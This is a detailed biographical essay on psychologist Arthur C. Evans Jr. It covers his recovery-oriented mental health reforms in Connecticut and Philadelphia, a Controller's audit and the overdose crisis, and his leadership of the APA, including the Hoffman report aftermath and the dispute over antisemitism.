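# Arthur C. Evans Jr.: from Philadelphia behavioral health commissioner to head of the American Psychological Association

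## Training and work in Connecticut's mental health system

Arthur C. Evans Jr. is a clinical and community psychologist who has been chief executive of the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest organization of psychologists in the United States, since March 2017. He figures in debates about artificial intelligence because many people now discuss their personal problems with chatbots, and under his leadership the APA has raised concerns about this with US senators and regulators. Before joining the APA, he spent nearly two decades in government, redesigning public mental health and addiction services in Connecticut and then in Philadelphia.

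### Education and clinical training

Evans trained in both clinical psychology, the assessment and treatment of individual people with mental disorders, and community psychology, which deals with the settings those people live in. A community psychologist might ask why the residents of one neighborhood never reach the clinic, or design a school program to prevent problems before anyone needs treatment. In an interview that White published as *The Recovery-focused Transformation of Addiction Treatment* (2011), Evans said he came to community psychology by accident. He had applied to the University of Maryland because the APA had approved its clinical program, and he did not know at the time what a community psychologist was. He took courses there in program evaluation and "ecological assessment", the study of people in their social surroundings, and he credits those courses with much of how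 he later ran public agencies.

Most short biographies of Evans leave out the dates of his degrees. He earned a bachelor's degree from Florida Atlantic University in 1982 and a master's in 1984, according to Sullivan (2017), in *FAU Honors Arthur Evans, Jr. as 2017 Hall of Fame Inductee*, and the university's *Celebrating Outstanding Alumni* (2017). *BSOS Alumni Address Spring Graduates*, from the UMD College of Behavioral and Social Sciences, dates his doctorate to 1990. His master's was in experimental psychology and his doctorate in clinical and community psychology, according to both the interview and CEO Update's *Evans eyes ambitious agenda as new CEO of psychological association*, a profile from his first year at the APA.

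Evans explained his motives most fully in a keynote at the 2023 European Congress of Psychology. *'It is in our DNA to change'* (Sutton, 2023) reports that he grew up in Florida in the 1960s, near enough to Kennedy Space Center to feel the ground shake at a launch, while people were still fighting for the right to eat at a lunch counter. He said his grandmother had grown up a "second class citizen". He started out as a music major who thought psychology was about reading minds, until a teacher won him over to experimental psychology. This does not quite match the earlier interview, in which he went to Florida Atlantic already meaning to become a clinical psychologist, though both can be true if the music came first. Later he was an intern at the APA, where he worked beside psychologists who did advocacy on Capitol Hill. He told the congress that he had first planned to treat individuals,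 but came away impressed by how many other ways psychologists could help.

Evans did his clinical internship at Yale University's School of Medicine, one of the few accredited places at the time that offered community work alongside clinical work. He saw children, families and people with serious mental illness. He also joined a prevention project in schools, evaluated programs and worked on a suicide prevention hotline. Several biographies, including PCC's *Arthur Evans* and Research!America's *Arthur C. Evans Jr., PhD*, also list a faculty appointment at the school. None gives dates for it, and their wording is so similar that they probably derive from one text. Evans listed the University of Pennsylvania as his affiliation by February 2005, so he most likely held the Yale post during his Connecticut years.

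Just out of graduate school, Evans became clinical director of the first freestanding medical detoxification program in New Haven. He told White that Esther Armmand, who hired him, taught him a lot about addiction and that she also taught him that a program has to fit into the larger system around it. He also built up a private practice.

### Joining the state department

Evans entered government in 1998 as director of managed care at the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services. The two fields together are usually called behavioral health. Such agencies provide public care partly through their own facilities and partly by paying private non-profit organizations to treat people. Connecticut law requires the department's commissioner to coordinate the two, according to the text of *17a-451* on Counsel Stack. The department had about 3,500 staff of its own. It did not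 have full control of the system, because the state's public health department licensed the programs and federal rules governed what providers could bill to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes.

Under managed care, whoever pays for treatment also decides which treatment to pay for and for how long. Private companies had given it a bad name by the late 1990s. Connecticut decided to run managed care itself because an outside management contract would have taken 20 percent of the funds, the state's commissioner, Thomas Kirk, explained in White's *Creating a Recovery-Oriented System of Care*, a September 2006 interview. Others had made that decision before Kirk became commissioner, and Evans led the work of carrying it out. He remains proud of the result because so many people had expected it to fail, but he gave no figures for what it changed.

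### Making recovery the state's policy

In the 1990s, mental health and addiction services mostly treated acute episodes, discharging patients once staff had reduced their symptoms or seen them through withdrawal. Recovery-oriented care aims to support a person's long-term life in the community, and treatment is one support alongside housing, work, family and help from people who have been through the same thing. *Practice Guidelines for Recovery-Oriented Behavioral Health Care* (Tondora and Davidson, 2006), a manual written at Yale for the department, distinguishes recovery, which is what a person does to manage a disorder and reclaim a life, from the recovery-oriented care that practitioners offer in support. Somebody can therefore be in recovery and still have symptoms, which puzzled clinicians who took the word to mean cure. Connecticut's definition also did not require abstinence, although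 a 2005 federal consensus statement made it part of recovery from alcohol and drug problems, as *Recovery-Oriented Systems of Care* (Davidson, Rowe and colleagues, 2021) notes.

The idea of designing services around recovery was present in the department before Evans arrived. Kirk, a psychologist who had directed an addiction agency in Stamford, argued for it before state legislators in October 1995, when he was being considered for deputy commissioner. Tight budgets strengthened his argument. The same people kept returning to detoxification and rehabilitation, and legislators and the governor's policy staff had begun to suggest limiting how many times a person could be admitted each year. Kirk instead wanted to know what the treatment was missing. Around the start of 1999, the department asked two advocacy groups, Advocacy Unlimited (for mental health) and the Connecticut Community for Addiction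 Recovery, to set out what a recovery-oriented system should value. Kirk said the groups were "like oil and water" at first, but they eventually agreed on 27 principles.

Kirk became commissioner in May 2000, with Evans as his deputy. The deputy had traditionally run operations, but Kirk took away most of that responsibility (Evans remembers it as all) and told Evans to run a research and development unit. Evans was to form work groups, identify the best practices in the department's recent projects and federal initiatives, and turn the advocates' principles into policy. The department discussed the resulting draft at retreats with providers, boards, patients and its own staff, and Kirk signed it in September 2002 as Commissioner's Policy Statement No. 83. According to Davidson and colleagues, no state behavioral health authority had adopted such a policy before.

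Climate for Health's *Dr. Arthur C. Evans Jr., PHD*, like several other biographies, calls Evans "instrumental" in putting the recovery framework in place. Kirk similarly said that Evans "created and guided much of this development effort", though he named Larry Davidson of Yale as critical too. Evans credits Kirk with the vision. Their accounts suggest that Kirk made the decision, the values came from people in recovery, and Evans had the job of turning them into a policy and a plan of work. In White's *Recovery-Focused Addiction Treatment*, a shorter version of the Evans interview, Evans said of that job that "we had to make it up as we went along".

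Evans and Kirk differ over the separate unit. Evans thinks the change could not have happened without staff devoted to it, and he likened the alternative to changing the tires on a train while driving it. Kirk also wanted a separate team, but he said the department had kept it away from operations for too long. One group was improving services, another was promoting recovery, and people did not connect the two. In 2002 and 2003 Kirk put both under a single goal. In his October slides, *Moving the Connecticut State System to a Recovery Model*, Evans (2003) lists a plan that "is not integrated" among the barriers to change, so he had evidently seen the problem too.

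### From a policy statement to daily practice

Signing the policy did not by itself change how clinics worked. Evans told White that, at an early meeting, he asked the leaders of a large community mental health center how their services were recovery-oriented. They replied that they did mental health and that their patients did not recover. By the time he left the state, he said, their program was the most advanced in the system. Others expected the effort to fade. His 2003 slides listed the obstacles: no agreement on the goal, unclear standards, no way to pass on new methods, no incentive to adopt them, and no feedback on whether anything had changed. The department's tools correspond fairly closely to that list.

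The values and the policy were meant to build agreement. Some of the 27 principles were surprisingly blunt for a consensus exercise, including "No outcomes, no income" and one that barred providers from overseeing themselves. The policy, Statement No. 83, made recovery the goal of the entire system and called for services that were easy to reach, had lasting effects, took account of culture and trauma, and were provided in the person's home community where possible.

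The standards had to describe practices an inspector could check. A draft Evans presented with Kirk and a colleague in early 2005 had eleven domains. The manual Tondora and Davidson completed in 2006, after Evans had left, has eight, each with a dozen or so concrete guidelines. Under these guidelines, agencies should pay people in recovery for time spent advising on services and give them a significant share of the seats on boards and committees. They should not turn anyone away for having symptoms or using drugs, and they should keep people who refuse help on their outreach lists. Patients set the goals in their care plans. Staff should treat a relapse as a sign of how severe the condition is, whereas many programs had treated it as grounds for discharge.

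To spread new methods, the department set up a Recovery Institute, which ran courses for the staff of provider agencies, and held a competition for "Centers of Excellence". The winners got expert consultation in one of six areas, such as outreach or assessment based on a person's strengths. The competition offered little money, and Kirk was surprised at how many applied.

Most of the organizations involved did not belong to the state, so a commissioner could not give them orders, but they depended on state funds, which gave them an incentive to cooperate. The department wrote recovery language into all its contracts and required each agency to assess its own recovery orientation on a scale that Davidson helped to develop. Agencies then drew up improvement plans and received coaching. Evans's slides specify a "non-punitive approach", presumably to keep providers honest about their shortcomings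 and willing to take part. The obvious weakness is that the agencies were scoring themselves for the department that funded them.

Meanwhile, Kirk's operations staff were fixing more practical problems. People in Hartford complained that they could not get into detoxification even when the official count showed empty beds, so the department rearranged the beds, opened a 24-hour telephone line and paid for taxis. It also scrapped a state-run program's rule against admitting anyone on a Friday afternoon. These changes may have done as much for patients as the recovery policy did, but Kirk does not link them to Evans in his account.

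### What the department could show for it

The fullest tally from the period is in *Implementing a Statewide Recovery-Oriented System of Care*, a February 2005 conference presentation by Kirk, Evans and Dailey. It reports 4,692 provider staff trained, 16 Centers of Excellence and two major conferences. It has no figures on patient outcomes before or after the policy.

It does list about $60 million in funding, including a $22.5 million federal grant for recovery services, $19 million in housing subsidies and $15 million for prevention. That complicates a claim Evans has often made since, that an agency can reorganize around recovery without new resources. In Connecticut, he told White, "I didn't have a budget", though he did have a very small one for training and consultation. The claim may well be right for his own unit. But by Kirk's count, the department as a whole brought in over $120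 million in federal awards between 1998 and 2006, and those grants paid for parts of the system that the policy was meant to reshape.

Kirk did cite one patient-level measure, the share of clients whom a program had actually linked to follow-up care within seven days of discharge. He said that tracking it significantly influenced readmissions, but he gave no numbers. With so many changes under way at once, even a clear fall in readmissions would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

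In *Resources for Recovery*, Evans (2003) offered families and staff evidence from a study of 269 severely disabled patients who left a Vermont psychiatric hospital in the mid-1950s. The study classed 34 percent as fully recovered and another 34 percent as significantly improved in social functioning. These findings are a good answer to clinicians who believe that such patients never recover, but they cannot show that Connecticut's policy made recovery more common.

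Recovery is hard to measure partly because people have different goals. The Connecticut department's own *Proposed Model of Mental Health Recovery* would judge providers by how well they help people reach those goals, in place of "arbitrary system indicators". This is faithful to the principle of recovery, but one person may want a job and another to see their children again, and such results are hard to add up across a state. In 2006 Kirk still described outcome measures as work in progress, and in 2010 Evans called the lack of them an Achilles heel of the whole movement. As late as 2021 Davidson and colleagues, who had helped to build the system and included two officials of the Connecticut department, wrote that the recovery-oriented system of care had "yet to be evaluated empirically", although studies had begun to support some of its parts, such as recovery support services.

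The policy lasted, although some people had expected it to fade. After Evans left for Philadelphia in 2004, the department made individual recovery plans compulsory, and its *Recovery Initiative* page still describes recovery as the theme that guides all its work.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry about how the idea changed as it spread. Once recovery came to mean a personal journey, officials could treat it as the person's own responsibility, and some used this to justify limiting or refusing care. The 2005 presentation had already left room for this reading. Its reply to providers who complain that they are overburdened is that responsibility "resides primarily with the person in recovery". Judging by everything else they put in place, Evans and Kirk meant this as respect for the patient's choices, but an agency short of funds could read it as a reason to limit care. Connecticut has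 since tried to correct the emphasis with an approach called "recovering citizenship", which counts a home, an income and acceptance by one's neighbors among the conditions that recovery depends on.

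## Running Philadelphia's behavioral health department

When Evans moved to Philadelphia in 2004, he took over a city office that was barely a year old. The office had its own managed care organization, which very few local governments have, and this gave the commissioner a large say in how the city spent Medicaid money on mental health and addiction treatment.

### The department and its budget

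The city set up the office by executive order in 2003 to oversee mental health, addiction and intellectual disability services, according to the Philadelphia City Controller's *Report on the City of Philadelphia HealthChoices Behavioral Health Program* (2021). Parts of the office had belonged to the health department, and WHYY's *Philly’s behavioral health chief leaving city post to lead American Psychological Association* calls Evans the office's first commissioner. Around 2012 the office became the Department of Behavioral Health and Intellectual disAbility Services (DBHIDS).

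Most of the treatment money passed through Community Behavioral Health (CBH), a non-profit organization that manages care for residents on Medicaid. Evans inherited CBH, which had opened in February 1997, according to its *Our Story*. Pennsylvania was then moving Medicaid into managed care under a program called HealthChoices, and it let each county run the behavioral health side itself or hire a company. Philadelphia was the only county to create its own organization, according to CBH's *An Overview of the Philadelphia HealthChoices Program* (2018), a briefing for the City Council. In 2017, CBH paid for the care of about 118,000 of the roughly 714,000 people who were eligible at some point that year. DBHIDS also managed services for about 36,000 uninsured people and 14,500 people with intellectual disabilities.

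Accounts of the department's budget range from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. OPEN MINDS's *Arthur C. Evans Jr., Ph.D*, a biography from his time as commissioner, gives $1 billion, as does the DBHIDS (2017) announcement of his successor in July 2017. A few months earlier, DBHIDS (2017) had told the City Council in budget testimony that it had $1.6 billion a year, including HealthChoices. Philadelphia Medicine's *Mayor's Task Force to Combat the Opioid Epidemic in Philadelphia Membership List* (2017) gives $1.2 billion, with no account of what it covers. The $1.5 billion in CBH's briefing is the budget for fiscal year 2019, after Evans had left.

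Much of the gap is probably the difference between budgeted and actual spending. The Controller's auditors put the HealthChoices budget at more than $1.3 billion a year and average expenses at nearly $1 billion. In fiscal year 2017, DBHIDS paid CBH $766.5 million for treatment and $157.9 million for CBH's own costs, which included a state levy. Less than 1 percent of the department's budget came from city revenue, so Evans was largely spending state and federal money under state and federal rules.

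### How Medicaid savings became new services

The state paid the city a fixed monthly sum for each person enrolled in Medicaid, whether or not that person used any care. When a clinic treated someone, it billed CBH, which checked the claim against the rates in the clinic's contract and paid it, usually at a set fee per service. CBH then invoiced DBHIDS weekly for what it had paid.

Because its income was fixed and its costs varied, the city could end a year with a loss or a surplus. It had to cover any loss, but it could keep a surplus of up to 3 percent and spend it on new behavioral health services once the state approved the plan. CBH itself kept none of the surplus, which a private company might have taken as profit.

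Philadelphia reportedly saved and reinvested more than $110 million in this way during Evans's tenure, which is a plausible amount. The National League of Cities' *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania* (2020), citing CBH's anniversary report, puts CBH's reinvestment over its first 20 years at $300 million, including $84 million in drug and alcohol services and $80 million in housing and homeless services. Evans was commissioner for about 12 of those years, which would account for $180 million if the reinvestment were spread evenly. Over 12 years, $110 million averages about $9 million a year, well below the $28 million that a 3 percent surplus would have come to in 2017.

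It is harder to show that Evans's reforms produced the savings. The reinvestment arrangement began before his tenure, and the surplus depends partly on the rate the state sets. Savings can also arise because fewer people need a hospital or because fewer people get care, and the total does not distinguish between the two.

### Recovery as city policy

Evans began moving the department toward recovery-oriented care in 2005, as he had in Connecticut. WHYY's *Philadelphia's Department of Behavioral Health broadening approach to care* reported that the department might previously have counted patients as successes if they stayed out of hospital and jail and off the streets. Evans also wanted them to have jobs and meaningful lives. White described the effort in *The Recovery-Focused Transformation of an Urban Behavioral Health Care System* as an attempt to integrate mental health and addiction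 services, which many systems still ran separately.

By the end of Evans's tenure, Philadelphia was inspecting its providers, whereas Connecticut had relied on agencies to score themselves. A joint team from DBHIDS and CBH visited each provider, read patient charts, held focus groups with staff and patients, and checked for recovery-oriented practices. Good providers could go up to three years before the next review, while weak ones were put on probation for six months and had to accept help.

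People with lived experience of mental illness or addiction also took part in this oversight. CBH employed some of them, and a separate Consumer Satisfaction Team, staffed entirely by service users and their relatives, asked patients what they thought of their care and met regularly with the department's leaders. They had less representation on CBH's board. CBH's 2018 briefing, from more than a year after Evans left, lists one consumer seat among 13, and that seat was vacant. This is well short of the "significant share" of board seats recommended in Connecticut's guidelines.

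The department's briefing shows that the number of children living in psychiatric residential centers fell 84 percent, from 1,834 in 2006 to 291 in 2017. The National League of Cities, citing a CBH annual report, gives a fall of 78 percent, from 2,723 to 609. The two sets of figures may count different things, but both show a large decline, consistent with the department's stated preference for treating children in the community. The decline does not by itself show that the children did better. Evans also shares the credit for it, since CBH worked with the city's child welfare agency to reduce placements.

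### Reaching people outside the clinics

Treatment reaches only people who already have a problem and come forward, so Evans took up a population health approach, working on the mental health of everyone in the city, including people who were well. OPEN MINDS's *A New Future For Behavioral Health* credits him with basing the department's reforms on public health strategies. These included screening people who had not asked for help, training the public to recognize mental health problems in others, and painting murals. In 2020 city officials told the National League of Cities that Philadelphia still needed to do more to prevent crises, such as through early childhood screening and mental health first aid courses.

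The murals came from Porch Light, a joint program with Mural Arts Philadelphia in which patients, artists, relatives and neighbors worked together. Its premise was that murals might help both the people who made them and the people who lived nearby. Researchers at the Yale School of Medicine, where Evans had trained, tested both effects in a four-year study, *Porch Light Program*. They worked in three neighborhoods and used comparison sites, interviewing individuals over time and surveying residents, according to DBHIDS's *Mural Arts / Porch Light Program*.

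Harvard Public Health, summarizing the 2015 evaluation, reports neighborhood-level gains in empathy, social trust and residents' views of their neighborhood, and less stigma around mental illness. The results for individuals, which a health department would care about most, were promising but weaker, and the evaluators recommended further study. The neighborhood findings also need some caution, because with only three neighborhoods, a new school or a bad summer in one of them could shift the averages, and a change in attitudes does not necessarily mean a change in health.

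### Did therapists change what they did?

Evans also wanted clinics to use psychotherapies that had worked in controlled research. He said in Psychiatric News' *Building Alliances Key to Recovery* (2013) that the department's first goal was treatment based on "strong empirical evidence" and tailored to the individual. From 2007 the department paid for training, mostly in forms of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which helps patients change thoughts and habits. One program, the Beck Community Initiative, gave therapists workshops and then six months of weekly consultation, during which experts rated recordings of their sessions.

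The separate programs kept running into the same obstacles, so in 2012 Evans convened a task force of academics and officials. The task force led to the Evidence-based Practice and Innovation Center (EPIC), which opened in 2013 and was meant to support the whole system. EPIC had a small staff, but it could work through the city's purchasing. It drew up contracts for evidence-based therapies, publicly designated the agencies that offered them, and created higher payment rates for some.

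*A repeated cross-sectional study of clinicians' use of psychotherapy techniques* (Beidas, Williams and colleagues, 2019) examined whether practice changed. The team, led from the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed therapists at 20 clinics for children and teenagers in 2013, 2015 and 2017. The 340 who took part, about 60 percent of those eligible, rated how often they used particular techniques with a typical client, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average use of CBT techniques rose from 3.18 to 3.37, a small increase of 6 percent, or 0.29 standard deviations. Use of psychodynamic techniques, which have less evidence behind them for young people, did not change, so therapists seem to have added some CBT without giving up what they already did.

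Training accounted for a good part of the rise. Each program a therapist attended was associated with a further 3 percent increase, and therapists who had attended two increased their use of CBT by about 10 percent over the period. After adjustment for training, the remaining rise over time was not statistically significant. This was a disappointing result for EPIC, which was meant to change practice across the system, including among therapists who had not taken the courses. CBT use also varied with clinic culture. It rose by 8 percent where staff described a culture of competence and of putting clients first, and fell by 2 percent where that culture was weak.

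The study has no comparison city, so the increase may be part of a national trend. It relies on therapists' own reports and did not measure whether patients got better. Evans co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent, though the team acknowledged that the change was modest.

Only about 50 of the 200 agencies in CBH's network had joined at least one of the training programs, according to *Non-participants in policy efforts to promote evidence-based practices*, even though the training was free. Some of the others may never have had the chance, because the department largely chose who took part in the early years. In the Beck program, the average competence score at the end of training was barely above the threshold for certification, and the effects of training fade without further support, as *Behavioral Nudges to Enhance Fidelity in Telehealth Sessions (BENEFITS)* notes.

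### The Controller's audit

When Evans left, the Philadelphia Inquirer commentary *Building on Arthur Evans' legacy* praised his "tremendous vision" and described the department as transformed. Four years later, the City Controller, the elected official who audits city agencies, gave the harshest assessment. Her office's audit covered July 2016 to June 2017, and Evans was commissioner for roughly the first two-thirds of that year. WHYY's *City Controller’s audit finds Philly’s behavioral health contractor overspent, lacked accountability* reported that this was the office's first performance audit of HealthChoices spending in 20 years.

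The finding closest to Evans's own reforms concerned the Community Integrated Recovery Centers, group treatment programs that CBH had run since 2007. CBH paid 13 providers a fixed amount for an agreed number of places, based on costs from a trial period in 2007. On average, the centers filled 65 percent of the places. The auditors calculated that $10.4 million of about $33 million went to unused places. They examined only one year, and described similar losses in earlier years as "likely" in their summary but "possible" in the detailed finding. The state had approved the arrangement, and paying a center to stay open when attendance dips can be justified, but a program that stays a third empty was planned for too many people. CBH told the auditors it had negotiated lower payments where attendance fell well below average, but they found only slight decreases. CBH changed the payment system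 in fiscal year 2019.

The auditors also tested 284 payments to 27 providers and found 149 cases of missing or deficient paperwork, including treatment plans and progress notes. The payments were not a statistical sample, so the error rate cannot be projected onto the whole system, and the auditors did not judge the quality of care. But CBH's own inspectors had already noted similar problems at many of these providers. One provider received bonuses of more than $500,000 in each of two years despite repeated citations for poor records, because the bonus formula relied on billing data. The auditors criticized DBHIDS for apparently not checking CBH's monitoring. This was partly a weakness of the design, since most members of CBH's supervising board were city employees.

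Evans's successors at DBHIDS argued that the audit had taken three years, that the auditors did not understand the field, and that their report contained inaccuracies. The Controller's office rejected this and blamed the department for many of the delays. The agencies were milder in public. Community Behavioral Health's *CBH acknowledges outcome of City Controller's audit* (2021) called the recommendations "narrow" and said that new leaders had already carried out many of them.

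### Overdose deaths and the mayor's task force

The worst public health failure of Evans's last years in Philadelphia was the rise in fatal overdoses. When Mayor Jim Kenney announced an opioid task force co-chaired by Evans and Health Commissioner Thomas Farley, the city expected 840 overdose deaths for 2016, according to the City of Philadelphia's *Mayor Addresses Opioid Crisis in Philadelphia*. The final count was 907, up from 702 in 2015, according to the *Final Report & Recommendations* (2017) of the Mayor's Task Force to Combat the Opioid Epidemic in Philadelphia. Philadelphia's overdose death rate in 2015 was about three times Chicago's and four times New York's.

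Much of this was outside the department's control. Doctors had overprescribed opioid painkillers for years, the city's heroin was unusually cheap and pure, and deaths involving fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid, rose from 9 in 2012 to 412 in 2016. But the department was responsible for treatment, and the task force described serious gaps in the system Evans had run for 12 years. Too few sites offered medications such as methadone and buprenorphine, which reduce opioid use and deaths, and many programs had restrictive hours. As Evans had also seen in Connecticut, patients often entered through detoxification and got no further treatment, which left them at greater risk of a fatal overdose.

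The department had begun to respond. It increased the number of places for buprenorphine treatment from about 100 to more than 1,000, and the number of people with opioid addiction who received medication nearly doubled between 2010 and 2017, according to the National League of Cities. But it was very late to require every halfway house to accept residents taking these medications. That rule, meant to reduce discrimination against them, took effect in June 2017, although the department had made recovery its policy in 2005.

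Evans attributed much of the difficulty to stigma. Before the task force reported, he said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Amidst Opioid Crisis, Safe Injection Sites Considered by Philadelphia's Mayor* (2017) that stigma "really complicates our ability to deal with this problem" and that 90 percent of people do not come into treatment. The task force's numbers are similar. About 25,000 people were in the city's publicly funded drug and alcohol treatment in 2016, while federal estimates put the number who needed treatment at 122,000 to 150,000. Stigma would explain part of that gap, but short hours and a shortage of medication would also keep people away.

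Evans left for the APA in February 2017 but stayed on as co-chair of the task force and signed its report that May. Its 18 recommendations included medication at every level of care, a direct handover to treatment after an overdose, and wider distribution of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. The report also recommended that the city explore sites where people could use drugs under supervision, a more contentious idea. More than 1,200 people died of overdoses in Philadelphia in 2017.

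## Leading the American Psychological Association since 2017

Evans became chief executive of the APA on March 20, 2017, according to PCC. His Philadelphia department had a budget nearly ten times the association's revenue, but its chain of command was simple, because he reported to the mayor. At the APA he answered to a board, a large council, several other governing groups and members ranging from therapists in private practice to laboratory researchers.

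### Who decides what at the APA

The APA publishes scientific journals, writes the profession's ethics code and accredits training programs. It is a charity, so US tax law limits how much it may lobby. A companion body, APA Services, has a different tax status and lobbies for psychologists' professional interests, such as the fees Medicare pays them.

The Council of Representatives, which had 178 members when Evans arrived, is the association's highest authority, according to CEO Update. It makes APA policy by voting on resolutions, which its own members can propose. In the *2025 Legislative Council New Business Form* (2025), for example, some members moved in August 2025 to replace the APA's resolution on antisemitism, which they called outdated and flawed. A 13-member board of directors oversees the association between Council meetings. The APA's members also elect a president, who serves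 for one year and chairs both bodies.

As chief executive, Evans runs a staff of more than 500 and can decide much of what they work on. He often speaks for the association, but the Council makes its policy. McKay, Bar-Halpern and Simmons (2026) report in *The American Psychological Association abandons its own science* that the Council adopted a new antisemitism resolution in February 2026 over the board's objections. A Council resolution is therefore weak evidence of what Evans thinks, and an opinion he gives in an interview is APA policy only if the Council has voted for it.

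### After the Hoffman report

When Evans arrived, the APA had been arguing for more than ten years about psychologists' role in interrogating detainees after the September 11 attacks. David Hoffman, an outside lawyer the association hired to investigate, reported in 2015 that key APA officials had "colluded" with the Department of Defense in 2005 to write loose ethical guidelines for military psychologists. The guidelines held those psychologists to little more than the military's own rules.

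Norman Anderson, the longtime chief executive, retired a year early after the report. The APA then barred psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations and appointed a commission to examine its ethics procedures. Cynthia Belar, the interim chief executive, made many of the hard decisions, which Evans said had helped him enormously. Several psychologists whom Hoffman had criticized rejected his findings and sued him and the APA for defamation a month before Evans started.

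Evans told CEO Update that the "overwhelming majority" of people accepted that the APA had needed to address some issues. He said that some believed there was more to do, and that he had to balance that against the risk of getting stuck. That is a reasonable position for a new chief executive, but it leaves unclear what, if anything, he thought remained to be done.

He also inherited money problems. A budgeting method introduced in 2016 had shown that the APA was heading for large deficits. The APA began 2017 expecting to lose $4.2 million, and by the end of the year Evans expected it to break even. Membership had been declining, partly because researchers were joining more specialized societies, and he wanted to win them back. The APA had opened its first membership office in 2015, so this effort had begun before he arrived.

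### Putting psychology to use

*Arthur C. Evans Jr*, a biography from the employee benefits research institute EBRI, says one of his top priorities is applying psychological science to "complex societal issues". In his 2023 keynote, reported by Sutton, Evans traced this priority to his years in government, when he kept running into problems that psychologists had studied and found that the officials dealing with them did not know the research existed. He began a strategic planning process at the APA in 2018 and told the congress that members and leaders had used the plan to ask for this kind of work.

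His main example was the APA's May 2023 "health advisory" on teenagers' use of social media. A health advisory reviews the evidence on a risk and makes recommendations, but has no legal force. The APA recommended, among other things, that adults monitor younger adolescents' use and that teenagers get training in how to use social media. Evans credited the label and the easily digestible form with 3 billion "media impressions". Impressions measure how often people could have come across a story, so the figure doesn't show whether any parents or teenagers changed their behavior. Evans seemed aware of this limitation, since he asked in the same speech how psychologists could know they had "truly made a difference".

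He also described working through other organizations. The APA contributed to the US Surgeon General's report on workplace mental health, and he recommended going to a consumer electronics show to tell influential people in technology how humans respond to humanlike robots. He said much of the rest of the job was internal repair, which he compared to the wiring and plumbing in television makeover shows.

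Evans brought the population health approach from Philadelphia, but he had fewer means of acting on it. As commissioner, he could write requirements into providers' contracts or pay higher rates for therapies he wanted more of. The APA pays for almost no one's treatment, so it has to persuade and train people instead. In 2022 its Council adopted a policy statement on psychology's role in advancing population health. The APA training session *Applying psychological science* covers how schools, families and communities can coordinate their support for young people's mental health. Access to care depends even more on decisions by others, chiefly lawmakers and insurers. In June 2020, Evans testified at a House hearing on bills to improve mental health care during the pandemic.

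The best-known step on racial equity during his tenure came in October 2021, when the Council formally apologized to people of color for the APA's role in promoting racism and its failure to challenge it. The history behind the apology included psychologists' support for eugenics and their use of tests to rank racial groups. In 1968, a group of Black psychologists had founded the independent Association of Black Psychologists because they thought the APA was neglecting Black communities and Black members of the profession.

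The Council issued the apology, so Evans cannot take sole credit or blame for it. In 2023, he focused on what has to follow such statements, telling the congress that psychologists would never have the impact they wanted unless they were willing to change their organizations and themselves.

### The dispute over antisemitism

The most damaging political dispute of Evans's tenure is about how the APA treats its Jewish members. In February 2025, a group called Psychologists Against Antisemitism sent the APA's president and board an open letter with 3,556 signatures, which Ancis (2025) published in *Open Letter to the American Psychological Association Demanding Accountability*. The signers included students, physicians and "concerned citizens", so the number does not show how many APA members agreed. In May, Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, urged the APA's leaders to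 investigate. He had spoken to whistleblowers, many of them longtime members, according to Jewish Insider's *Torres warns American Psychological Association to address ‘persistent and pernicious’ antisemitism* (2025). The Republican-led House Committee on Education and Workforce (2025) opened its own inquiry with a letter to the APA's president on December 12.

The committee's Republican staff released a report of about 20 pages on October 29, 2026. It alleged that "radical activist-academics" had taken over the APA to promote an ideology that demonizes Israel, and that the APA's leaders had repeatedly failed to confront antisemitism (Quinn, 2026, *House Committee Accuses APA of Fostering Antisemitism*). The staff examined thousands of internal emails, drafts and other records, so the report rests on more than complaints, but they chose which records to quote.

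One of the committee staff's main examples is the APA's response to the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Before publishing a statement, APA leaders consulted the American Arab, Middle Eastern and North African Psychological Association, an affiliated group. Edelson (2026) reports in *‘George Floyd represents Gazans’* that the group's incoming president objected to calling the assault a terrorist attack, and its sitting president asked for an emphasis on violence on both sides. The published statement condemned the "violent attack by Hamas on Israel" and did not use the word "terrorism". The staff count this as minimizing the attack. Since the statement condemned the attack and named Hamas, their charge rests largely on the omission of that word and how it came about.

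The private emails are harder to defend. On October 12, 2023, Cynthia de las Fuentes, then president-elect, wrote that "George Floyd is representative of Gazans". Floyd was a Black man whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. She likened police officers to people who would pursue the goals of Zionism by any means, and added "Not all police and not all Jews". The Jerusalem Post's *US House committee claims systemic antisemitism within psychological association* says she compared the Hamas attack to Floyd's murder, but in the words it quotes, she compares Floyd to the people of Gaza. *Jewish Psychologists Complained About Hate. An APA Official Responded* (Silbiger, 2026) reports that when Jewish psychologists complained of hostility in June 2025, the chief diversity officer, Maysa Akbar, wrote "Sigh!" in an internal response. Another senior official wrote of "the Jews who are so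 angry at us". Staff also declined to complete a survey on antisemitism from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish civil rights organization, because they thought its purpose was to find fault.

Other parts of the case concern members' posts on the email lists of APA divisions, including "Kudos to Hamas" and defenses of the attack as resistance. The posts help explain why Jewish colleagues felt unwelcome, but in an association of this size they are poor evidence of what its leaders believe. Some of the criticisms concern individual conference panels, and Quinn notes that the report also objects to members' criticism of Israel and Zionism.

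The dispute reached APA policy in February 2026, when the Council voted 127 to 37 for the new antisemitism resolution. The text warns of the "weaponization" of antisemitism and relies on the Jerusalem Declaration, a definition written by scholars that leaves more room for criticism of Israel than the one many governments use. McKay and his co-authors object that the text risks casting doubt on people who report antisemitism. They add that its four concrete examples all concern Israel, so it gives little help in recognizing prejudice at work. As an example, they cite a list of "Zionist therapists" that a counselor published in 2024, urging colleagues not to refer patients to them. Some of those listed had reportedly never spoken publicly about Israel and seem to have been included because their names sounded Jewish.

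Supporters of the change had argued that the old resolution did not treat antisemitism as a core part of white supremacy, tied to other forms of racism. In *The Weaponizers of Antisemitism Have Come for the American Psychological Association* (Eidelson, 2025), the psychologist Roy Eidelson accuses some colleagues of using false charges of antisemitism to silence criticism of Israel and punish supporters of Palestinian rights. His accusation may fit some of the complaints, but it does not explain the emails, in which officials dismissed Jewish members' concerns rather than defending anyone's right to criticize a government.

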